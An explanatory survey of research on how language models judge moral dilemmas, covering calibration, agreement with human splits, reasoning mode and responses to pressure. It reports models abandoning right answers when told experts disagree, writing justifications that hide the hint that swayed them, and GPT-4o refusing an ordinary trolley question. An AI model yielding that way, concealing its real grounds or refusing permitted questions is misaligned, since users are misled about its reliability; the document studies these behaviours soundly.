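Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* used the same method on 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model gave 60 answers to each of 302 dilemmas adapted from MoralChoice. Most models now had a clear preference on most dilemmas. For most developers, newer releases followed the moral rules more than older ones did.

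An average can hide this kind of decisiveness. A model that always breaks the rule in half of the dilemmas and never breaks it in the other half has an average probability of 50%, just like a model that can't decide about any of them. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report boundary mass, the share of dilemmas on which the model's probability of choosing an action is within a set distance δ of one half:

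boundary mass = (dilemmas with |p − 0.5| ≤ δ) / (all dilemmas)

With δ set to 0.2, a dilemma counts if the probability is between 30% and 70%.

For comparison, the researchers put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people and treated the share who chose each action as that action's probability. People split 70/30 or more evenly on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, a boundary mass of 0.6. The boundary mass for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models was at most 0.2, or four dilemmas.

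The human figure is rough. Each participant saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so only about 33 people would have judged the basic version. Most participants were Europeans under 35. The researchers told them to follow their gut feeling, and more reflection might have made them more divided or less.

A model can have a boundary mass close to the human figure without having good judgment. Two small older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.5 and 0.65. But when the researchers sorted the dilemmas by whether people favoured breaking the rule, favoured keeping it or were split, these models matched people on only 30% to 35% of them, about as well as picking a category at random. Part of Llama 2's apparent doubt may also come from the scoring, which counts a version as 50% when a model gives no valid answer to it. Llama 2 refused or gave invalid answers far more often than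 the other models.

Larger models tended to be more decisive. Across 108 dilemmas, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had probabilities between 40% and 60% on 17% of them, compared with about 6% for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are probably much larger. These groups also differ in their training, so capability may not be what makes the larger models more decisive.

Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning mode off for the main test. Turning it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed their average probability of breaking the rule by at most 2.5 percentage points, except in one case where Qwen's changed by more. These averages could hide shifts in opposite directions on individual dilemmas.

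A model can also choose the same answer consistently but change it when given new information. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models never chose the ban at first, but always chose it once the researchers spelled out the harm it would prevent. People's answers shifted only moderately. The added detail was morally relevant, so changing the answer may have been reasonable, but anyone who was nearly certain at first should already have considered that a ban might prevent harm.

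### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* found a similar difference between people and models. It used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and only one of each pair could receive a kidney. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own most common choice less often, from 0.2% of the time (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). A model's most common choice sometimes differed from the human majority's. For instance, some models favoured patients with fewer dependants.

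These figures come from repeating the questions in the same form. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs. If one patient in each pair has the better claim, at least 5 of the model's 28 preferences across the two orders are wrong, so at most 82% are right. In the original order, the model repeated its preferred answer about 94% of the time. If that rate reflects the model's confidence, the model was probably overconfident by at least 12 percentage points. GPT-4o changed its preference in one pair and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, so not all models have this problem.

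In another part of the study, the researchers chose pairs of patients on which people disagree. Models and people mostly agreed when one patient had the advantage in every respect, but in several of the controversial cases most models preferred the patient most people rejected. For example, models gave more weight than people did to how many years a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

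The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it in all kinds of cases, while models rarely did. They also tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to a few models, but models still rarely expressed indecision.

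Further training made models express more doubt, mostly in the wrong cases. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the last ten. None of these models had chosen the coin flip before this training, and afterwards they chose it fairly often. But in more than 60% of those cases, the person had picked a patient. The models also failed to choose the coin flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen it.

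Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the prompt described the two patients but not the person whose decision the model had to predict, and people may hesitate over different cases. If people chose a quarter of cases at random to decide by coin flip, and a model also flipped a coin in a quarter of cases, three-quarters of the model's flips would fall in cases where the person had made a choice, even though both flipped coins equally often.

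### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Dilemmas about trolleys and kidneys are unlike the problems most people bring to a chatbot. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person asked whether they were wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The paper's Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma.

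The researchers asked ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given. They then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable:

gap = |share of people − share of model answers|

The average gap was 25 percentage points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. It was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as people became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for GPT models was about 34 points. If people split 50/50, a gap of that size means the model gives one of the two answers about 84% of the time. Even the best models often settled on one answer on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

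The gap grows with disagreement partly because of simple arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap of 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% do, even if the majority were right every time.

Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model narrowed the average gap only slightly, to 22 points, and the gap was still about 30 points on the most divisive dilemmas. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values.

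The models judged rewritten versions of the posts that the Reddit users had judged. Many models were trained on posts from the forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from there. Details lost in the rewriting may account for some of the gap.

### Conflicts between values

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a model with one person. The researchers put ten cases to 1,649 American adults and 23 models, the most recent of which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each case asks how an AI assistant should respond when two values conflict. In one, a user with little savings wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can go through the practical risks first or simply write the letter.

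The participants judged every case twice, with the options in opposite orders. The models answered 21 wordings of each case, also in both orders. This table gives the results for six of the cases. The first two columns of figures leave out anyone who switched answers between the two orders, and the last two give the share who switched.

| Answer most people chose | People | Models | People who switched | Model answers that switched |
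|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the risks before writing the resignation letter | 64% | 98% | 12% | 9% |
| Tell a patient who is stopping chemotherapy how it affects survival | 62% | 99% | 16% | 3% |
| Recommend the cheaper of two building contractors | 52% | 65% | 18% | 30% |
| Give a journalist all the evidence about a drug | 53% | 48% | 19% | 27% |
| Include contested research in a paper on racial achievement gaps | 57% | 15% | 27% | 20% |
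| Write a satirical sketch with its gender stereotypes | 74% | 30% | 18% | 14% |

The models were nearly unanimous in the letter and chemotherapy cases, where more than a third of people disagreed with the majority. In five of the ten cases, fewer than half of the models' answers matched the view of most people.

The models look less decisive once the switches are counted. They switched answers in about 18% of pairs on average across the ten cases, and so did people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because people also had time to reconsider between their answers. Mitic and colleagues found that people took longer over the cases on which they switched, which suggests that they were torn. A model may instead switch because it favours whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second.

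In each of the six model families studied, newer versions tended to switch less. The average fell from 22% in the oldest versions to 16% in the newest. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests two of the models Anthropic has released since, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, for a related problem, a bias towards "yes" or "no" in moral verdicts.

### Why one judge need not match the split

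Many of these studies treat a model as too decisive if it is more one-sided than people are. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, expected models to have no clear preference on ambiguous dilemmas. But a 60/40 split among people doesn't imply that one judge should be 60% confident.

Suppose that people split 60/40 on each of 100 dilemmas and that the majority is right on 90 of them. Daniel always agrees with the majority, so he is right 90% of the time and should be 90% confident. The average person is right less often:

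0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 out of 100

If the majority is right on only 50 of the dilemmas, both Daniel and the average person should be 50% confident. In either case, Daniel would be wrong to be 60% confident. A close split may still be a reason for doubt, as the conciliatory view of disagreement implies. The strength of that reason depends on who disagrees, and 33 people following their gut feelings may not be Daniel's peers.

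The spread of opinion in a group also differs from the doubt within each person. In the case about racial achievement gaps, people split 57/43. If each person had answered at random with those chances, only about half would have given the same answer twice:

0.565² + 0.435² ≈ 0.51

In fact 73% did. If everyone was equally steady, each person would have had to favour one answer about 84% of the time to produce that figure:

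0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

So a typical person's sampled confidence was probably nearer 84% than 57%, though some people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled opinions. A model that gives the same answer 84% of the time would therefore be about as confident as a typical person, even though it would look overconfident compared with the group as a whole.

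The members may still be poorly calibrated. If one answer is right, at most 57% of the people who kept their answer can be right, so an average confidence of 84% would make them overconfident by at least 27 points. But Mitic and colleagues told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so many may have been reporting a preference.

### Why sampled confidence is not belief

A judge can give the same answer every time without being sure of it. Suppose Ruth is 55% sure that the younger of two patients has the better claim to a kidney. If she has to choose, she should pick the younger patient every time, because any other policy makes her less likely to be right. Her sampled confidence would then be 100%.

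The same is true when Ruth can flip a coin. Choosing the younger patient gives her a 55% chance of being right, and the coin gives her 50%. If she cares only about choosing the right patient, she should flip the coin only when she is exactly 50% sure. People may flip it for other reasons, such as because it seems fairer to both patients or because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. So a model that never flips the coin could be as unsure as a person who often does.

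Sampled confidence also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the answer is a single letter, the rule is:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, without changing anything the model has learned. As the temperature approaches 0, the share of A answers approaches 100%.

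*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that when four models answered each of a set of moral dilemmas 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, all 100 answers were the same in 52% of the combinations of model and dilemma. The share was 64% for GPT-4o and 33% for Mistral Large. It was 70% when the choice was between saving many people and saving a few, and 40% when it was between the young and the old. The temperature was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. How often a model repeats an answer therefore gives some indication of how strongly it favours that answer, but the frequency can't be read directly as a percentage of belief.

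MoralChoice, the kidney study and the Reddit study didn't ask models to state their confidence. Doing so would avoid the temperature problem, but the results would still be sensitive to wording.

### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among models limits how accurate their answers can be, just as it does for philosophers. In the journalist case, the models' answers split 48/52 after Mitic and colleagues left out the pairs that switched. If one option is better, at most 52% of those answers can be right. The larger share averages about 80% across all ten cases, so average confidence above 80% in the answers that didn't switch would be too high. The same calculation for people gives a limit of about 60%.

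Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other 91% of the time on 500 short moral questions, compared with 88% for human annotators. On everyday cases, the models also overlapped more than the annotators did in the moral principles they cited. This higher agreement doesn't show that the models are more accurate, because models with similar training may share mistakes. Machidon and colleagues also compare the models with the majority of annotators, but they don't treat the majority as the moral truth.

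### A defence of the human standard

The kidney researchers defend comparing one model with a crowd, which they knew some people consider unfair. They don't regard the model as a population, but they argue that when many users put their cases to a single system, what matters is whether its pattern of answers matches that of human judgments. A model that always returns the same answer may make that answer look authoritative and hide the fact that reasonable people disagree, which makes a decision harder to contest.

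There is good reason to worry about uniformity. If 100 doctors each decide one case and all follow the same model, a mistaken value can affect every patient, whereas it would affect only some of them if the doctors had different values and decided for themselves.

But the argument is about whether a model represents people fairly, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Matching the human split could also lead to unfair treatment. If a model favoured the younger patient 83% of the time and the older one 17% of the time, two older patients in identical circumstances could receive opposite recommendations by chance. The model could instead make the same recommendation each time, state its confidence and add that about one person in six would choose the other patient. Doctors and patients would then know the decision was open to dispute.

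## What happens to moral judgments when models reason longer

A model may give the same answer to a moral dilemma nearly every time only because it hasn't worked through the problem. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, so researchers can ask the same model a question with and without extended reasoning.

Having the same model reason for longer is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing large models with small ones, or reasoning models with ordinary ones, because two models can also differ in their training data, in the human ratings that shaped their answers and in how readily they refuse a question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. An earlier study had found that o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than GPT-4o, an ordinary model. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o's low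 rate came from safety refusals triggered by the question "Should I...?" When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, 99% of GPT-4o's answers were utilitarian. Reasoning models still tended to give more utilitarian answers than ordinary ones about pushing someone off a footbridge.

Comparing one model's answers with reasoning on and off holds its training constant. But the answers vary by chance, so researchers need several in each mode before they can attribute a change to reasoning.

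### Five models with reasoning on and off

In a 2026 experiment, five models judged whether the act in each of 100 moral scenarios was permissible. The models were DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judged every scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

Reasoning hardly changed how much the models agreed overall. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. This fits Sauter and Schirmer's smaller check, in which reasoning mode barely changed two models' average answers.

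Without reasoning, at least one of the five models dissented on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.026), but not after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the analysis.

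Agreement on these 21 scenarios might also have risen somewhat if the models had simply answered again without reasoning. These were the scenarios on which they had disagreed without reasoning the first time, and some of that disagreement was probably chance. On the other 79 scenarios agreement had been perfect, so it could only fall, and on four of them one model dissented once reasoning was on. Running the models twice without reasoning would show how much of the change came from chance.

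If each disputed scenario has one right answer, the split among the models limits their accuracy, as it does for philosophers. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that the models split four to one on 15 scenarios and three to two on six:

(15 × 80% + 6 × 60%) / 21 ≈ 74%

At most 74% of the verdicts on those scenarios could be right. With reasoning on, the limit rose to between 78% and 83%, depending on how the agreeing pairs were distributed. The models could therefore have become more accurate, but could also have come to share more mistakes.

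Each model also named the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rights). Reasoning changed these labels more often than it changed verdicts:

| Model | Verdict changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 fell within the same ranges. Much of the change in labels may have nothing to do with reasoning, because the labels were less stable than the verdicts to begin with. Even within one mode, a model's three answers could differ in their label on up to 22 of the 100 scenarios, but in their verdict on no more than seven. The change in labels is therefore not clear evidence that the models found new justifications for the same verdicts.

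The most encouraging result came from scenarios written in three versions, each with different kinds of people. DeepSeek's verdict differed between versions in 30% of these scenarios without reasoning and 10% with it. The rate fell from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and was 10% in both modes for Claude and Gemini. If the differences between the people were irrelevant, reasoning removed some errors. In one scenario, however, DeepSeek judged it acceptable for an unemployed parent with hungry children to steal food, but not for a middle-class professional who didn't want to pay. Most people would consider that difference relevant, so treating the cases alike would not be an improvement.

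The experiment used the lightest reasoning setting each company offered. Qwen produced an average of 2,639 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while Claude produced only 33, or about two sentences. Claude's steady verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the effect of long reflection. The experiment on philosophers has the same limitation, because their extra reflection lasted less than two minutes.

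### Confidence with and without reasoning

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but the experiment's main conclusions aren't about these ratings. In the published examples, all five models allowed diverting the trolley in Switch, with ratings from 3 to 5. Four rejected pushing the stranger in Footbridge, each with a rating of 4. Gemini, the only model that allowed it, gave a rating of 5. One example can't establish a pattern, but researchers could use the public raw responses to check whether reasoning changes the ratings and whether the ratings are lower on the disputed scenarios.

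A LessWrong post, *how does reasoning affect ethical moral task results*, compares confidence at different levels of reasoning. Its author tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking on and off, using four prompts that ranged from asking for an immediate answer to asking for arguments against the model's first intuition. Confidence fell as reasoning increased, but so did accuracy on questions with labelled answers, so calibration may not have improved. The test covered one model and 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The author suspects that the more adversarial prompts pushed the model to switch answers, which could have lowered accuracy without changing the quality of its reasoning.

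### Entropy as a predictor of unstable verdicts

A model's sampled confidence may still be informative if it is lower on the verdicts that are easiest to overturn. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used. For each conflict, four ordinary models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

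For 200 of the conflicts, the researchers asked each model 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. As with the two-answer version in MoralChoice, the result runs from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an even spread). If a model blames the other person in 12 of 15 answers and no one in the remaining three, its entropy is about 0.31. A ten-to-five split gives about 0.40.

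The researchers then changed how the stories were told. Some changes were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Some retold the story in the third person or removed the forum's usual language. Others added a hint about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would change if the models judged the same story again. Shifts in point of view changed 24.3%.

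In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the models blamed him.

Verdicts with higher entropy were more likely to change. To avoid counting the same random variation twice, the researchers calculated entropy from 14 of the answers and measured changes against the one they left out. The correlation between entropy and the rate of change ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer because they avoid this double counting. In the researchers' statistical model, a verdict with an entropy of about 0.05 had a 15–25% chance of changing,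 while one with an entropy of 0.4 had a 35–55% chance.

This is a partial sign of calibration. If the changes to the story are irrelevant, a model that changes its verdict must be wrong in at least one version. The models were therefore less consistent on cases where they were more likely to be wrong. Wright found the same kind of discrimination in people.

The level of confidence could still be too high. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, which implies a sampled confidence of about 99%. Yet changing the point of view altered 17.2% of its verdicts. If point of view is irrelevant, each changed pair contains at least one wrong verdict, which makes at least 8.6% of all verdicts across the two versions wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy would then be at most about 91%, and it would be overconfident by at least 7 points or so. The estimate is rough because the researchers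 used a low temperature, which makes answers more uniform. They also accept that retelling a story can subtly change who seems responsible.

The models' entropy was a better guide to how stable their verdicts were than the wording of their explanations. Retelling a story in the third person changed more verdicts than any other edit to the text, but it made the explanations sound slightly more certain, a difference of less than one word in a thousand.

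### Whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while leaving the stories alone. Asking a model to explain itself before giving its verdict, instead of afterwards, is a simple way to make it reason first. This changed 22.8% of verdicts, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%, although it asked for no extra reasoning at all. It is therefore hard to credit the first change to better thinking.

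The researchers then tested four models that reason at length: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. These changed 19.4% of their verdicts, while the ordinary models changed 22–28% between pairs of structured instructions. The reasoning models were far from stable, though they may have been slightly steadier than the ordinary ones. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning, because the two groups were different models.

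Three of these models showed their reasoning, and in 45.8% of cases it included some checking, such as considering another interpretation. When a model checked its conclusion under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never checked. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the instability, since when one model checked its conclusion about a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. A user could therefore treat visible checking as a warning that the verdict is unstable, even if checking does nothing to make it more reliable.

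### Yielding to good and bad corrections

A model should change its mind when someone corrects a mistake, so stability is not always a virtue. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models yielded more readily to good corrections than to bad ones. Each question had two possible answers. After a model answered, the researchers asked again and attached a note that gave no reasons, for example one claiming that leading experts considered a particular option the only correct answer.

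They used three measures:

1. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of right answers that a model abandons when the note supports the wrong option.
2. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the note supports the right option.
3. Compliance asymmetry is the ratio of the two, A = BCR / HCR.

A model that corrects 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 20% of its right ones has an asymmetry ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means the model yields equally often to good and bad corrections. The researchers also repeated the test, prompting for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer.

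| Questions | Prompt | HCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer only | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Factual | Reasoning first | 47.4% | 1.18 |
| Moral | Answer only | 37.1% | 1.04 |
| Moral | Reasoning first | 50.7% | 1.01 |

The values of A are averages of the nine models' ratios. On factual questions, models yielded more often to good corrections. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones. With reasoning, they corrected 51.0% and abandoned 50.7%, so they changed their answers more often but were still about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. When Kim and Flanigan told them to judge independently of other people's opinions, both rates fell to about 17%.

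The moral result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers took their moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark with labelled answers, and before any pressure the models matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Suppose Daniel answers by tossing a coin, and abandons his answer 37% of the time when he hears that experts disagree. He will abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate, because he has no more reason to keep the right ones. Models at chance should therefore show an asymmetry close to 1, whether or not they could recognise good moral advice.

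In the LessWrong test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored surprisingly low on ETHICS, at roughly 60–70% even with prompts that told it to challenge its own answer. Kim and Flanigan may have made the items confusing when they turned them into two-option questions. A fairer comparison would use moral questions that models answer about as accurately as the factual ones. Nobody could calculate the asymmetry for contested questions, because the formula requires knowing which corrections are good.

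The results show how easily models give up an answer, and high confidence did little to prevent this on moral questions. For seven of the models, Kim and Flanigan could see the probability each model assigned to its first answer. The table gives the share of right answers that models then abandoned.

| Confidence in first answer | Factual | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 50–70% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
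| 70–90% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 90% | 19.3% | 41.2% |

On factual questions, but not on moral ones, the models were much more likely to keep their most confident answers, as a well-calibrated adviser would. This counts against the more hopeful result about entropy, but the two can be reconciled, because a claim about what experts think puts more direct pressure on a model than a change in how a story is told. The table also pools different models, so the low figure in the first row could come from one or two models that are unsure of everything but rarely change their answers.

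The average effect of reasoning on yielding also depends heavily on one model. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, abandoned 11.5% of its correct moral answers without reasoning and 90.7% with it. Without this model, the average increase in yielding drops from about 14 percentage points to 5. Six of the nine models yielded more with reasoning, and three yielded less.

GPT-4o is a more worrying case because it is far more capable. When the note cited experts on a moral question, it changed 10% of its right answers without reasoning, 32% after a sentence or two of reasoning and 56% when it could reason at length. This may be rational, since an unsure person has some reason to reconsider on hearing that leading experts unanimously disagree. But the prompt for short reasoning told the models to ignore irrelevant social noise, and the note gave them no argument to assess. None of the nine models used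 a built-in reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

### How the pressure entered the reasoning

Kim and Flanigan also had a model classify 500 pieces of reasoning that ended in a harmful change of answer. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer was wrong. For example, one tested model correctly explained that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency, concluded that option B was incorrect, and then chose B. This happened in only 16.0% of the moral cases. In another 81.6%, the reasoning itself was flawed and led to the answer that the note supported. In one such case, a tested model argued that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is commonly accepted.

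A reader can catch the first kind of mistake because the reasoning contradicts the answer, but the second kind is harder to catch because the two agree. Classifying mistakes this way is less reliable for moral questions, since calling an argument flawed often requires a moral judgment, but the example about the boss is a clear mistake. Commonly accepted views may still be wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the reasoning a model writes can come too late to explain its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. The researchers could predict these cases from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, about as well as another model could after reading all of the reasoning.

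That evidence concerns hints, and an unchanged answer is more ambiguous. When a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, researchers often assume the reasoning is more likely to be an afterthought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that this mostly happens on questions where the model already has strong beliefs. But someone who multiplies 7 by 8 on paper usually gets the answer she had in her head, and her working still checks it. The models in the five-model experiment, which changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts, may have been checking their first answers or only defending them.

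### Whether the explanations are decoration

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had other models classify the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At stage 4 they appeal to rules and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles and universal rights.

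About half of human adults reason at stage 4 and about 20% at stages 5 and 6, the top two stages. Among the models' responses, 86% were at stages 5 and 6. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model to answer as a moral philosopher made a significant difference. Models also scored at much the same stage whatever the dilemma was about.

These results show that high-minded language is a poor measure of moral judgment, because even small models produce it. They don't show that the language has no reasoning behind it. Ethics professors would probably also appeal to abstract principles in all six dilemmas, and that alone wouldn't mean they weren't reasoning. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models to give the kind of answer Kohlberg ranks highest, which makes their argument partly circular. They also acknowledge that the models doing the scoring may give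 higher scores to the same language.

Their more direct evidence is "moral decoupling", in which a model justifies its choice with stage 5 or 6 language but chooses what someone at stage 3 or 4 would choose. It was strongest in some mid-sized models and weakest in the largest models trained for reasoning, which is some evidence in favour of reasoning. The measure is questionable, though, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons and not their choices. In one of the dilemmas, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. A person at any stage can defend either choice, so the choice alone doesn't reveal a lower stage of reasoning.

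### How the scoring affects the results

Models can also score poorly on moral reasoning because of how their answers are scored. Each dilemma in MoReBench comes with a list of points that a good analysis should cover, and another model checks responses against that list. Scale AI says a panel of 53 philosophy experts curated the benchmark. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the scores underestimate models, because an answer can be reasonable without covering every point on the list.

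When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 listed the considerations in 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had, their lists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what was on the philosophers' lists. Their ordinary answers had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%. The models evidently recognised many considerations that they left out of their answers.

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good responses. Some combined several demands or required a point to appear in a particular form. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 44% of the criteria, the average score for 13 models' original answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

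That increase shows how much scores depend on the wording of the criteria, but it is less convincing evidence that models reason well. Both models that did the revising were also among those scored. After the revision, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Either small models analyse moral dilemmas almost as well as much larger ones, or the revised test is too easy to distinguish them. Zhu and Lazar accept that the test doesn't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. For calibration, that step matters more than how many considerations a model lists, since it could name every one and still be far too sure of how they balance out.

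Models seem to be able to identify doubt as part of a good analysis. In a comparison of lists for 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 829 cases in which a point about uncertainty or the limits of one's perspective appeared only on a model's list, and 285 in which one appeared only on the philosophers'. Yet models often leave doubt out of their own reasoning. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) asked four models for ordinary step-by-step reasoning about 100 everyday dilemmas. Depending on the model, up to 72% of the reasoning traces contained no hedge or acknowledged unknown before settling on an action.

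A prompt that required a section on uncertainty reduced this to between 1% and 24%. That drop is expected, and it is weak evidence about calibration, because a model that expresses the same doubt about every dilemma doesn't help users tell the hard ones from the easy ones.

### Better reasoning or better rationalising

If longer reasoning improves moral judgment, it should make verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant details and to pressure that comes without reasons. The results for different versions of the same scenario provide some support for this, while those for changed instructions provide very little. The results for social pressure are evidence against it, at least for older models with simple prompts. If reasoning only helps models rationalise, their verdicts should stay the same while their arguments become longer and more polished. The stable verdicts and changing labels in the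 five-model experiment fit that explanation, but they would also be expected if the models' first answers were mostly sound.

The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to trust the longer answer. Suppose Ruth asks a model whether it would be wrong to serve lamb to her guests. It says yes at once, and says yes again after a long period of reasoning. If each answer had an independent 70% chance of being right, their agreement should raise her confidence to about 84%:

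0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

If a model would have defended its first answer whatever it was, its second answer adds no evidence. A reader who was 70% confident in the first answer should stay at 70%, though the long argument might make her feel much surer. How confident she should be depends on how often reasoning would have overturned the first answer if it had been wrong. Researchers can measure that on logic puzzles, but not on the ethics of eating lamb. On moral questions, they can plant an irrelevant hint or reverse the order of two cases, then see whether reasoning removes the effect or only produces a better argument for the biased answer.

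## Whether to defer to a more capable AI on moral questions

Deference means adopting someone's judgment because of who gave it, without being persuaded by the reasons. Patients defer to doctors about drug doses, usually with good reason. If AI models become better reasoners than people, someone deciding whether to eat meat may wonder whether to defer to one.

### How people rate moral advice from AI

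The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to evaluate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o. On average, participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. A researcher discussing the result in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* described the difference as slight.

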